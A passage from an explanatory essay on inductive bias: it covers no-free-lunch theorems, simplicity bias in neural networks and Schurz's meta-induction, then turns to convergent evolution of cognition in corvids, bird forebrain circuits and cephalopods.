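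The label takes three bits, but the genome would also have to specify the detector that assigns it by sorting natural things from artificial ones. Mehta and Bonner's best labels came from CLIP, a network with millions of weights, and their simplest labels, from raw pixels, failed. An outer loop could search for detectors small enough to fit in a genome, keeping those whose labels best prepared a network to learn new things. If the resulting networks also agreed with people about the lizard, the leaf and the horse, without having learned from any human labels, that would support Quine's explanation much better than any of these experiments does.

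## No-free-lunch theorems and whether the world favours some biases

Quine's explanation requires a world with regularities, so that natural selection can favour one standard of similarity over another. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible tasks, every learner does equally well on examples it has not seen, which seems to leave selection nothing to favour. Researchers call his result and several related ones no-free-lunch theorems.

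### A proof on three bits

A rule that takes three bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1 has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. Each rule is therefore a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 different rules. A learner sees the outputs for five inputs and has to guess the other three.

Suppose a rule gives 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 100, and 1 for 011. It could give either 0 or 1 for each of the unseen strings 101, 110 and 111, so eight rules fit the five examples. One of them gives 1 whenever at least two bits are 1, and so gives 1 for all three unseen strings, while another gives 1 only for 011. The table shows how many unseen answers three learners get right under each of the eight rules.

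| True answers for 101, 110, 111 | Learner that guesses 1, 1, 1 | Learner that guesses 0, 0, 0 | Learner that guesses 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average is the same for any learner, even one that guesses by tossing a coin. Any guess for one unseen input agrees with four of the eight rules. Three unseen inputs therefore give 12 correct guesses across the eight rules, or 1.5 per rule. The same holds for each of the 32 sets of five answers that the learner might have seen, so the average over all 256 rules is also 1.5.

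Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives the general version. There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible answers. A learning algorithm is any procedure that turns m training examples into a guess at the true rule f, and C is its error on inputs outside the training set. Then

Σ P(C | f, m), summed over every possible rule f, is the same for every learning algorithm

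where P(C | f, m) is the probability of ending up with error C when the true rule is f.

The theorem covers only error on inputs the learner hasn't seen, so remembering the training examples doesn't help. It also requires a measure of error that treats all wrong answers alike. Squared error doesn't do this if the learner can answer 0.5 when the truth is 0 or 1. Answering 0.5 always gives an error of 0.25, while answering 0 or 1 gives an error of 0 or 1 equally often, which averages 0.5. A learner that always answers 0.5 therefore has a lower error, even averaged over all rules, than one that always answers 0 or 1.

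### The premise that does the work

The proof gives all eight completions equal weight. This is equivalent to deciding each unseen answer by a fair coin flip, so even a learner that had seen seven of the eight answers could predict the last no better than chance. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that this assumption describes a universe in which learning is impossible.

Weighting all rules equally implies strong beliefs about the world. For a rule with 1,000 inputs, it implies more than 99% certainty that between 45% and 55% of the answers are 1. It also isn't the only even-handed choice. For a rule with eight inputs, someone could instead treat every number of 1s from zero to eight as equally likely, and then treat all arrangements of that number as equally likely. If the first five answers were all 0, the next would then be 0 with probability 6/7, and a learner that guessed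 0 for the remaining three would get 2.6 right on average. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this kind of reasoning in the eighteenth century.

Zador cites Wolpert's theorem for a weaker claim, that every learner does badly on some data. We can show this without averaging. For any learner, we can choose the three unseen answers to be the opposite of its guesses, so that it gets none right. A learner that favoured the rule behind those answers would get all three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, think the uniform average has no justification. They recommend the weaker version, in which any procedure that uses only data will fail in some situation where another would succeed.

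The weaker version is enough to support Zador's point that animals, like machines, must have some restriction on what they can learn. It doesn't imply that all restrictions are equally good or that each habitat needs its own narrow learner, although people often cite the theorems for the second claim. One bias might suit nearly every task that occurs, if those tasks have enough in common.

### The case from physics

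Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, asked how a network with a few million weights can tell cats from dogs. There are 256^1,000,000 possible grey images with a million pixels and 256 shades. An arbitrary rule would need a separate probability for each image, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. Networks of feasible size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, but that fraction includes useful ones.

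Their answer is that physical processes generate only a minute fraction of the possible images, and that the two fractions match. They work with H(x) = −ln p(x | y), which measures how improbable an image x is if it shows y, such as a cat. Physicists call the corresponding quantity an energy function, or Hamiltonian. Expanded in the pixel values, it is

H(x) = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

and each h is a number that a model has to specify. The table counts these numbers for a million pixels, adding one assumption at a time.

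| Assumption | Numbers to specify |
|---|---|
| Low order: no term multiplies more than two pixels | 500 billion |
| Locality as well: pixels interact only with their eight neighbours | 6 million |
| Symmetry as well: the same numbers apply everywhere in the image | 7 |

Physics gives some reason to expect each of these. The known fundamental laws involve low-order terms, act between neighbouring points, and are the same everywhere. A convolution builds in the last two properties.

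Neural networks also handle low-order terms cheaply, because four units can multiply two numbers. For almost any smooth function σ that the units might compute, and small u and v,

[σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / 4σ″(0) ≈ uv

where σ″(0) measures how sharply σ curves at zero. With σ(x) = eˣ and u = v = 0.1, the left side is 0.01003 and the right side is 0.01.

The remaining property is hierarchy. An image results from a series of steps, such as a cat's pose, then the lighting, then the camera, and a network with many layers can deal with them in stages. Lin and colleagues prove that using more layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. Multiplying 32 numbers in a single layer takes at least 2³² units, or over four billion. A deeper network that multiplies the numbers in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on, needs 31 multiplications at four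 units each, or 124 units.

These theorems are about what networks can compute, not what they learn. Alessandro Favero, Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart studied learning more directly in 2021, using idealised versions of convolutional networks. The networks had to learn a sum of functions that each depended on a small patch of the input. When the learner also looked at small patches, how fast its error fell depended on the size of the patch, not the size of the whole input. In a simple case, halving the error takes about 2ˢ times as many examples, where s is the number of input values the learner combines. That is 8 times as many for a patch of 3 values, but about a million times as many for a whole input of 20. Using the same weights everywhere helped much less than looking at small patches. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also treats locality as central to why deep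 learning works, along with compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that low-order polynomials are the wrong functions to care about, because seven numbers can describe a texture like clouds or static but not a cat. Recognising a dog from pixels depends on more complicated statistical patterns, and the interesting question is how networks find them. I think this is a good objection to the focus on low order, but a much weaker one to locality and hierarchy, since a network can build complicated patterns out of small local ones.

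Local physics doesn't make every question about the world local. Whether a long tangled line is one piece or two depends on the whole picture, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of network can't answer such questions by adding up evidence from small patches. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) therefore claims only that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. If that is right, an animal's biases work partly because of what it needs. A different animal in the same world might need answers that local methods can't supply.

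### Compressible data and simple networks

A more general argument replaces the particular regularities of physics with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string. Fewer than one in 500 strings can be shortened by even ten bits, so a uniform average over all rules is almost entirely an average over rules with no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are much more compressible and that neural networks are biased towards data of this kind.

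They first prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a million yes-or-no labels come from coin tosses, and a network has a description of 10,000 bits. The network can almost certainly predict the labels at most about 1% better than guessing, measured in bits, because a better one could be used to compress random data. The description-length bound is consistent with this, because no network with a short description gets a low training error on random labels.

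The same reasoning gives a way to test whether real labels are random. If a network gives the right label probability p, we can store that label in −log₂ p bits. For a problem with ten classes, a plain list takes 3.3 bits per label, and a network that is 90% sure of the right answer reduces this to 0.15. The total length also includes the bits needed to describe the network. Goldblum and colleagues calculated this total for a range of tables of data and for two sets of small photographs. In most cases it was well below the length of a plain list, which rules out random labels.

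They then tried a convolutional network on data it was not designed for. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small network on the images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the network predicted well, and a bound based only on its compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy. This shows that a preference for simple rules can be a large part of what a network needs to predict well. But the tables were not a neutral sample, because people usually publish a table for machine learning when they expect some columns to predict another.

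Two further experiments used language models. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and larger versions of the model favoured short formulas more strongly. But GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of human text and could have picked up the preference there, so they also generated strings of ten symbols with an untrained GPT-2, whose weights were random. It produced strings that repeat a short unit, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, far more often than chance would. An untrained network therefore has some kind of simplicity bias, but a bias towards repetition is narrow and would not help predict that 10 follows 2, 4, 6, 8.

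In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis at Oxford measured the bias directly, on the same kind of rule as in the three-bit example. They gave a small network random weights ten billion times and recorded which seven-bit rule it computed each time. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such rules, so if all were equally likely, a repeat would be extremely unlikely. Instead, some rules came up many times, and these were simple in the sense that a compression method could greatly shorten their list of 128 answers.

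In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard, Louis and colleagues trained networks on half of the 128 answers. The networks predicted the other half well when the rule was simple and did no better than guessing when it was complex. Starting with much larger random weights weakened the networks' preference for simple rules, and they then predicted those rules less well. These results are consistent with Wolpert's theorem because nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ rules are complex, so the average accuracy over all of them is still 50%.

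Earlier, Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random until the network fitted its training data. The two methods arrived at particular rules with similar probabilities, which supports Wilson's view that simple solutions are common among the weights that fit.

### Simplicity depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity requires a choice of programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the difference hardly matters for a million labels. For three-bit inputs, however, the choice of language can determine which rule is simplest. A language with a single symbol for "1 only for 011" would make that the simplest rule in the example above.

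This is the same problem as Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need a longer phrase to define green than to define grue. The simplicity of Goldblum's number sequences also depends on which terms are basic, because the formulas could use only the number 2, the position i and three operations. If prime numbers had been built in, 2, 3, 5, 7 would have been one of the simplest sequences.

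Universal induction gives each hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Its supporters consider this a modest assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the method assumes only that the world has some structure, without specifying which. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies that a preference for short programs is still a prior, so its advantages depend on an assumption like any other. Both points seem right to me. The assumption matters little when data are plentiful but a lot when they are scarce, as they are for a newborn animal.

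Development is the closest thing an animal has to a programming language, because it determines which brains are simple to specify. Development itself evolved, so selection may have made some useful brains easier to specify, though that also depends on past environments.

### Whether a good record justifies a bias

Even if simple, local rules have worked well so far, expecting them to work on the next problem assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what needs to be shown. David Hume made this argument about induction in the eighteenth century. Choosing a bias by some higher-level method doesn't avoid the problem because, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out, the choice of method also needs defending.

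Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, which engineers routinely use to choose between methods. They train several candidates on part of the data, test them on the rest, and keep the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert's theorem implies that the two do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all rules. He admits he can't imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he argues that preferring cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

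Anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does worse on a test sample, can keep up with cross-validation by winning often but narrowly. Suppose there are a million inputs, and two candidates are each right about exactly half of them. On a test sample of 100, one gets 60 right and the other 40. On the remaining inputs, the first gets 499,940 right and the second 499,960, so the candidate that did worse on the sample does better on the rest by 20 inputs. Nearly all rules leave the candidates this close to equal, which gives anti-cross-validation a huge number of tiny wins. Cross-validation wins by a lot on the rare rules where one candidate is much better. The totals balance only if we give every rule equal weight, whether or not it has a pattern.

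Sterkenburg and Grünwald use guarantees from learning theory to defend cross-validation. If test examples come from the same source as the training data, then

expected error of cross-validation ≤ expected error of the best candidate + √(ln k / n)

for k candidates and n examples, in a simple version that trains on half the data and tests on the other half. Anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the worst candidate. The first method is therefore better relative to any given set of candidates, whatever the true rule is. Wolpert objects that such guarantees fix the true rule and average over possible data, whereas a real learner knows its data and not the rule. He also says they can't establish anything about unseen inputs without an assumption about which rules are likely. Strictly that is correct, but with a million inputs, the part of the score that his objection leaves open is the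 20 in the example.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that most standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning the set of rules the user considers. A method that picks the rule with the fewest training errors will come close to the best rule in the set. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, its expected error is within 1.9 percentage points of the best rule's. The user therefore has to justify the model, and can do so case by case from what they know about the problem, without first showing that nature as a whole is uniform.

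This justification is relative, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no model has an absolute one. Defending a model usually means pointing to earlier experience, which itself relied on an earlier model, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this regress and conclude that machine learning inherits Hume's problem without making it worse. They also admit that the division into method and model fits deep learning poorly, since much of a network's bias comes from its architecture and training together, and nobody states it as a set of rules. The division fits brains poorly for the same reason.

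### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes a strategy for using other people's predictions, whatever methods they use. He claims that it is the best available strategy in every possible world, but he doesn't try to show that induction will succeed.

A crude version copies whichever method has the best record so far, but if two forecasters take turns being right, someone who always switches to the current leader can be wrong every time. Schurz's version instead averages the forecasts, giving more weight to methods that have done better. Mathematicians who study online learning have proved that a strategy of this type, with suitable weights, falls behind the best of K methods by at most about √(ln K / 2n) per round after n rounds. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, that bound is 3.4 percentage points, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The proof uses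 no probabilities, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the events. Since ordinary induction has the best record so far, Schurz concludes that people are justified in using it.

This looks like a free lunch. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, argues in reply that in the long run the uniform average gives zero probability to all the worlds in which his strategy beats the others, so they never affect the result. There are infinitely many such worlds, and they are the only ones where intelligent prediction has a chance. He concedes a small loss in the short run, which he thinks is worth accepting because the strategy does well in regular worlds and avoids disasters in irregular ones.

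Wolpert replies that meta-induction is a free lunch, but not a new kind. His theorems compare two methods' separate average scores, so one method could still sometimes win by a lot and never lose by much, which is in effect Schurz's guarantee. Wolpert suggests that an asymmetry like this could one day explain why cross-validation is better than its opposite. But he denies that the guarantee justifies induction as scientists practise it. Scientists compare only a handful of theories and don't switch between them after every observation, so the guarantee is weak for them.

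Wolpert and Schurz also disagree about whether the theorems assume a uniform prior. Wolpert says they don't, since he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and gets the same result by averaging over all possible priors instead. Schurz replies that this second average assumes a uniform prior over the priors. The three-bit example supports him, because averaging evenly over every way of distributing probability among the 256 rules gives each rule a probability of 1/256. Wolpert can still reasonably say that anyone who prefers another prior should defend it.

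A more important limit here is that Schurz's guarantee covers only the methods whose predictions the strategy can access. If those methods all predict badly, the strategy will too.

### Selection and new environments

Natural selection has a guarantee much like Schurz's. Suppose a population starts with K equally common variants that breed true, and each variant multiplies by its own fitness in every generation. After n generations, the population is at least 1/K as large as it would have been if everyone had belonged to the most successful variant. With 1,000 variants and 10,000 generations, the shortfall is at most 0.07% per generation on average, however the environment changed. Real populations differ from this model because variants die out, mate with one another and affect one another's fitness.

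So selection can find biases that fit past environments without anyone assuming that nature is uniform. But the calculation compares a lineage only with variants it actually contained, over generations that have already happened. Wolpert's example of two professors applies equally well to two inherited biases. If Smith has always done better than Jones, there are, counting all possible worlds equally, as many in which Jones now overtakes Smith as in which Smith stays ahead.

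Hardly anyone believes that all those worlds are equally likely, and evidence from physics and compression is a good reason to doubt it. Some biases, such as locality, are likely to hold from one place to another. Others depend on facts that can change in a few years. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for millions of years was the open sea, but on beaches with street lamps many now crawl inland.

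## Convergent evolution of cognition in distantly related animals

If some inductive biases suit the world better than others, natural selection should find the better ones more than once. Lineages that separated long ago come close to repeated runs of evolution. When two of them have separately evolved the same mechanism, that is some evidence that the problem it solves has few other good solutions.

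The strength of this evidence depends on how many times a solution evolved independently. Suppose a problem has four equally good solutions and each lineage settles on one by chance. Two lineages will agree one time in four, and ten will all agree one time in 262,144 (4⁹). But if all ten inherited the solution from a single ancestor, it evolved only once, and their agreement is no evidence about the problem. Biologists therefore have to count separate origins, which is harder than counting species.

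### How many times the eye evolved

Octopuses and people both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, the retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only small clusters of light-sensitive cells. The camera eye is therefore a standard example of convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. The two eyes also differ in ways that fit separate origins. In humans, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina.

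In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr concluded that light-sensitive organs had evolved 40 to 65 times, essentially from scratch. *The new biology* describes how genetic findings challenged this count in the 1990s. Animals across many groups detect light with related proteins, the opsins, and mutations in versions of one gene, *Pax6*, damage the eyes of flies, mice and people. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on the mouse version of *Pax6* in the wrong part of a developing fly, and the fly grew extra eye units there. These were fly eye units, so the gene can start eye development without specifying the kind of eye.

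Some biologists took the gene *Pax6* as a sign that all eyes have one origin. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* argues instead that the gene is older than eyes and that insects and vertebrates recruited it separately. This is an example of deep homology, in which separately evolved traits are built using developmental genes inherited from a common ancestor. Another gene, *Distal-less*, helps build butterfly eyespots, the limbs of land vertebrates and the tube feet of starfish, and nobody thinks these are versions of one ancestral organ. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* (2023) adds that insect compound eyes and vertebrate eyes begin in different places in the embryo. The number of origins depends on the part of the eye. Opsins are older than any camera eye, while lenses evolved several times.

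Parallel evolution involves closer relatives, which evolve the same trait through changes in the same genes. According to *What to compare and how*, several species of fruit fly evolved black wing spots through changes in the regulation of one gene, *yellow*. Because these flies develop in nearly the same way, the same few mutations are likely to produce a spot in each. Similarly, two architecture searches that use the same list of operations may arrive at the same design as much because of the list as because of the task.

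### Memory, tools and planning in corvids

The lineages of birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago. Much of the evidence that they evolved similar kinds of intelligence comes from corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays.

Many corvids hide food and return for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts on one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms on the other, with 120 hours between the two sessions. The birds could search the tray four hours after the second session, when the worms were either 4 hours old and fresh or 124 hours old and rotten. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts. Birds that had learned that worms rot searched first for worms after 4 hours and for peanuts after 124 hours. A control group, which had always found fresh worms, searched first for worms in both cases. The researchers had removed the food and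 changed the sand before the test, so smell could not guide the birds. The jays apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested whether scrub jays plan ahead. Eight jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one where they always got breakfast and one where they never did. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts to hide, and the birds stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment the rooms offered different breakfasts, and the jays stored each food mainly where it was usually missing. They may have been anticipating the next morning, but an inherited rule to store a food where they have found none of it would produce the same behaviour in both experiments.

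In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens that dropping a particular stone into a box released food. They then took the box away, let each bird choose one object from a tray, and returned the box 15 minutes later. The ravens chose the stone about 80% of the time, and nearly 90% of the time when the delay was 17 hours. Ravens don't use tools in the wild, so their choices are unlikely to come from a specialised tool-using instinct.

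Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated learner with no ability to plan could do much the same. Whenever one thing led to another, the value of the first moved a little towards the value of the second. Food made the box valuable, and the box made the stone valuable. The learner then picked the stone even with no box in sight, as it would have picked any object that had preceded food as often. Lind's model matched results from both ravens and great apes. If the model is right, the two groups may behave alike because they share a simple way of learning that is far older than either.

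A feat by a New Caledonian crow that looked like insight turned out to be partly routine. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that a captive crow called Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook in nine of ten trials, then used it to lift a small bucket of food. In 2016 Christian Rutz's group watched 18 wild-caught crows make tools from plant stems, and 10 of them bent the stems. Betty probably applied a habit of her species to a new material. Hand-raised New Caledonian crows also start using twigs as tools without seeing it done, so they inherit at least some of the habit.

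Researchers also compare species on self-control, usually by offering a choice between a worse reward now and a better one later. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these experiments and described the three groups' abilities as comparable. But individuals of one species can differ a great deal, as *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* (2019) points out, and a handful of birds may not represent their species well.

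Tests that share a name can also measure different things. In the largest comparison, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 567 animals from 36 species two tasks, including reaching around a transparent tube for food instead of grabbing directly at it. Species with larger brains did better. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) argues that this conclusion gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Resisting a direct grab is a different skill from waiting for a better reward. The link with brain size also looked weaker in 2016, when Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, with brains of around 15 grams, did about as well on the tube task as chimpanzees, with brains of nearly 400 grams.

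### Number and place in the bird brain

Neural recordings can show whether birds and mammals solve a problem in the same way. Andreas Nieder's laboratory trained crows to remember the number of dots in a set and pick out another set with the same number. In the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region at the back of the crow's forebrain, some neurons respond most to a particular number. A neuron that responds most to four dots responds less to three or five and hardly at all to one. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys respond similarly, and in both animals the responses become less precise as the numbers grow, so telling five from four is harder than telling two from one.

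Kirschhock and Nieder (2022), in *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity*, trained crows to peck as many times as a display instructed. Some neurons signalled the number of pecks the crow was about to make, and their activity predicted when it would peck too few or too many times. These neurons therefore probably help to guide the pecking, and don't just respond to how the display looks.

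The NCL and the prefrontal cortex evolved largely separately, which suggests convergence. But reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can also judge number, according to *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (2020). The common ancestor of birds and mammals may already have had a rough sense of number, which each lineage could have expanded in a different part of the brain. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for number representation in a region that processes vision, so the NCL may not be the only region where birds represent number.

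Nieder's group has also reported a case where bird and human brains don't seem to match. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, recorded from the hippocampus of two crows while they compared sets of dots. Hardly any neurons responded to number, although the same crows had many number neurons in the NCL. In the human hippocampus, 12% to 15% of neurons respond to categories. The study tested only two crows and one kind of category, so it can't rule out such neurons in birds, but the bird and human hippocampus may divide tasks with the rest of the brain differently.

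Place cells, which in rats respond to particular locations, look like a better match. Payne, Lynch and Aronov (2021), in *Neural representations of space in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, found them in tufted titmice, which hide many seeds and remember where they put them. As in rats, the cells were more common towards one end of the hippocampus. The titmice also had sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of synchronised activity that help rats store memories. Zebra finches, which don't hide food, had fewer place cells. Columbia University's *Mind the (small) gap between the mammal and non-mammal navigation system* (2021) suggests that the demands of hiding food could explain the difference.

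But birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor, as Payne and colleagues acknowledge. Place cells in titmice and rats may therefore have evolved once instead of twice, and *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* (2022) takes this view. Even if place cells were inherited, the system varies between species. In pigeons, according to *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* (2022), true place cells make up only 7.5% of the cells that respond to location, though few recordings have come from the layers most likely to contain them. The bird hippocampus also lacks the clear three layers and mostly one-way circuit of the mammalian one. Precise layering is evidently not essential for spatial abilities, though, since *Context-Dependent Egr1 Expression in the Avian Hippocampus* (2016) reports that damage to the bird hippocampus harms them in much the same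 way.

Two findings in another food-hiding bird, the black-capped chickadee, may be closer to convergence. The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* reports that a chickadee's place cells respond when the bird looks at a spot, as well as when it goes there. Some neurons in the monkey hippocampus also respond to where the animal is looking. This similarity could arise because monkeys and chickadees both explore by looking around, whereas rats rely more on smell and touch. Chickadees also produce a distinctive pattern of hippocampal activity each time they hide a seed. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (2026) calls these patterns barcodes. They differ from the activity when the bird visits the same spot without hiding anything, so a bird could use them to keep memories of neighbouring stores apart.

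### Similar circuits built from different cells

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it includes the six-layered cortex, but in birds most of it looks like a set of lumps, which made birds' intelligence puzzling for more than a century. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, passed polarised light through thin slices of pigeon brain to find the direction of the nerve fibres. In the sensory areas, one set of fibres ran parallel to the borders between regions and another ran at right angles to it, as in the cortex.

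Tracers injected into pigeon and barn owl brains showed a repeated circuit. One group of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus and passes them to a second group, while other neurons send the results to distant parts of the brain. Vision, hearing and touch all use a version of this circuit. The back of the nidopallium, which contains the NCL, lacks the regular fibre layout of the sensory areas. So if crows resemble pigeons in this, their number neurons are in a region that looks much less like cortex than the sensory areas do, and those neurons can't depend on that layout.

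Stacho and colleagues think the circuit probably existed in the last common ancestor of birds and mammals. Harvey Karten had argued since the 1960s that the two circuits have a common origin. Many embryologists disagree, because the largest of the bird's sensory regions grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the cortex does.

In February 2025 *Science* published three papers on the question. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed soon after the injection kept the chemical, so the researchers could work out the order in which a circuit's parts appeared.

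| Region | Order in which the circuit's neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | Output neurons, then input neurons, then the neurons that link them |
| Gecko, upper pallium | Output neurons first |
| Gecko, lower pallium | Input neurons first |
| Chick, lower pallium | Input neurons first |
| Chick, upper pallium | No order related to the neuron's role |

The team also compared gene activity in early-forming chick and mouse neurons, taking 3,123 from each species and sorting them together by similarity. Of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which make up the main pathway of the circuit, four came almost entirely from one species. All four groups of inhibitory neurons were mixed. The researchers concluded that the inhibitory neurons are inherited and that the circuits evolved separately.

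That conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit would still develop as it did in the ancestor. Development can change while the adult structure stays the same, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues admit that their methods can't rule this out, although they think convergence is the simpler explanation. The gecko results leave some room for inheritance. If geckos and mice both build the output neurons of the upper circuit first, their common ancestor might have done so too, and birds might have changed the order later. But the team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage and did no statistical tests on them.

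The other two papers agree with much of this. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025) finds that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory types are also similar in the hippocampal region but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium. The hippocampal similarity supports the idea that place cells are inherited. The paper also describes convergence within the chicken brain, where neurons in the upper and lower pallium start out different and become more alike late in development. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control gene activity and again found inhibitory neurons more similar than excitatory ones.

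Birds and mammals probably evolved similar sensory circuits by partly separate routes, but both started with the same inhibitory neurons, the same thalamus and many of the same genes. They are therefore only partly independent examples of convergent evolution.

### Cephalopods

Cephalopods (octopuses, cuttlefish and squid) are a better test, since their closest living relatives are animals like snails and clams. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates had at most a small, simple brain.

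*Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021) reports an experiment much like the one with scrub jays. Cuttlefish learned that two kinds of prey were available at two places. After a meal, the less preferred prey was available again within one hour and the preferred prey only after three. To do well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. People's memory for events tends to decline with age, but old cuttlefish did as well as young ones.

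In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* (2020), cuttlefish took an average of 56 trials to learn to choose one panel after seeing a crab and another after smelling one. The researchers then presented a crab and waited before offering the panels. The reported statistics correspond to nine of nine animals choosing correctly after one hour and eight of nine after three. A cuttlefish could pass this test by remembering a learned link between a crab's smell and a panel, without recalling the event as a person would.

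Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested self-control in six cuttlefish in 2021. The animals could eat a piece of prawn at once or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. They waited 50 to 130 seconds, about as long as some large-brained vertebrates, and those that waited longest also learned fastest in a separate task. When they could see the shrimp but not get it, they didn't wait. The researchers suggested that patience might come from camouflage, because a cuttlefish spends much of its time hidden and motionless, and every attempt to feed exposes it to predators. If so, cuttlefish evolved self-control for a different reason than the tool use or social life often proposed for apes and crows.

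The octopus's vertical lobe matters for learning and memory, and scientists have long compared it with the hippocampus. Signals from about 1.8 million input neurons spread to a much larger number of tiny neurons, then converge on about 65,000 output cells. In *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025) report 22 million of the tiny neurons and about 400,000 inhibitory cells that balance them. As in the hippocampus, intense use strengthens the lobe's connections for a long time, an effect called long-term potentiation. In 2008 Tal Shomrat, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues strengthened these connections electrically before teaching octopuses not to attack a crab. The animals remembered the lesson poorly the next day, presumably because their connections could strengthen little further during learning.

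The resemblance is weaker in the details. In the best-studied hippocampal connections, potentiation depends on a receptor called NMDA, but in the octopus it does not. *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) describes the architecture of cephalopod learning circuits as evolving in a "radically different" way from that of mammals. The site of potentiation also differs among cephalopods. Shomrat, Hochner and colleagues reported in 2011 that it occurs in the octopus where signals spread out to the tiny neurons, and in the cuttlefish where they converge on the output cells. Both animals learn well, so potentiation at either site can support learning.

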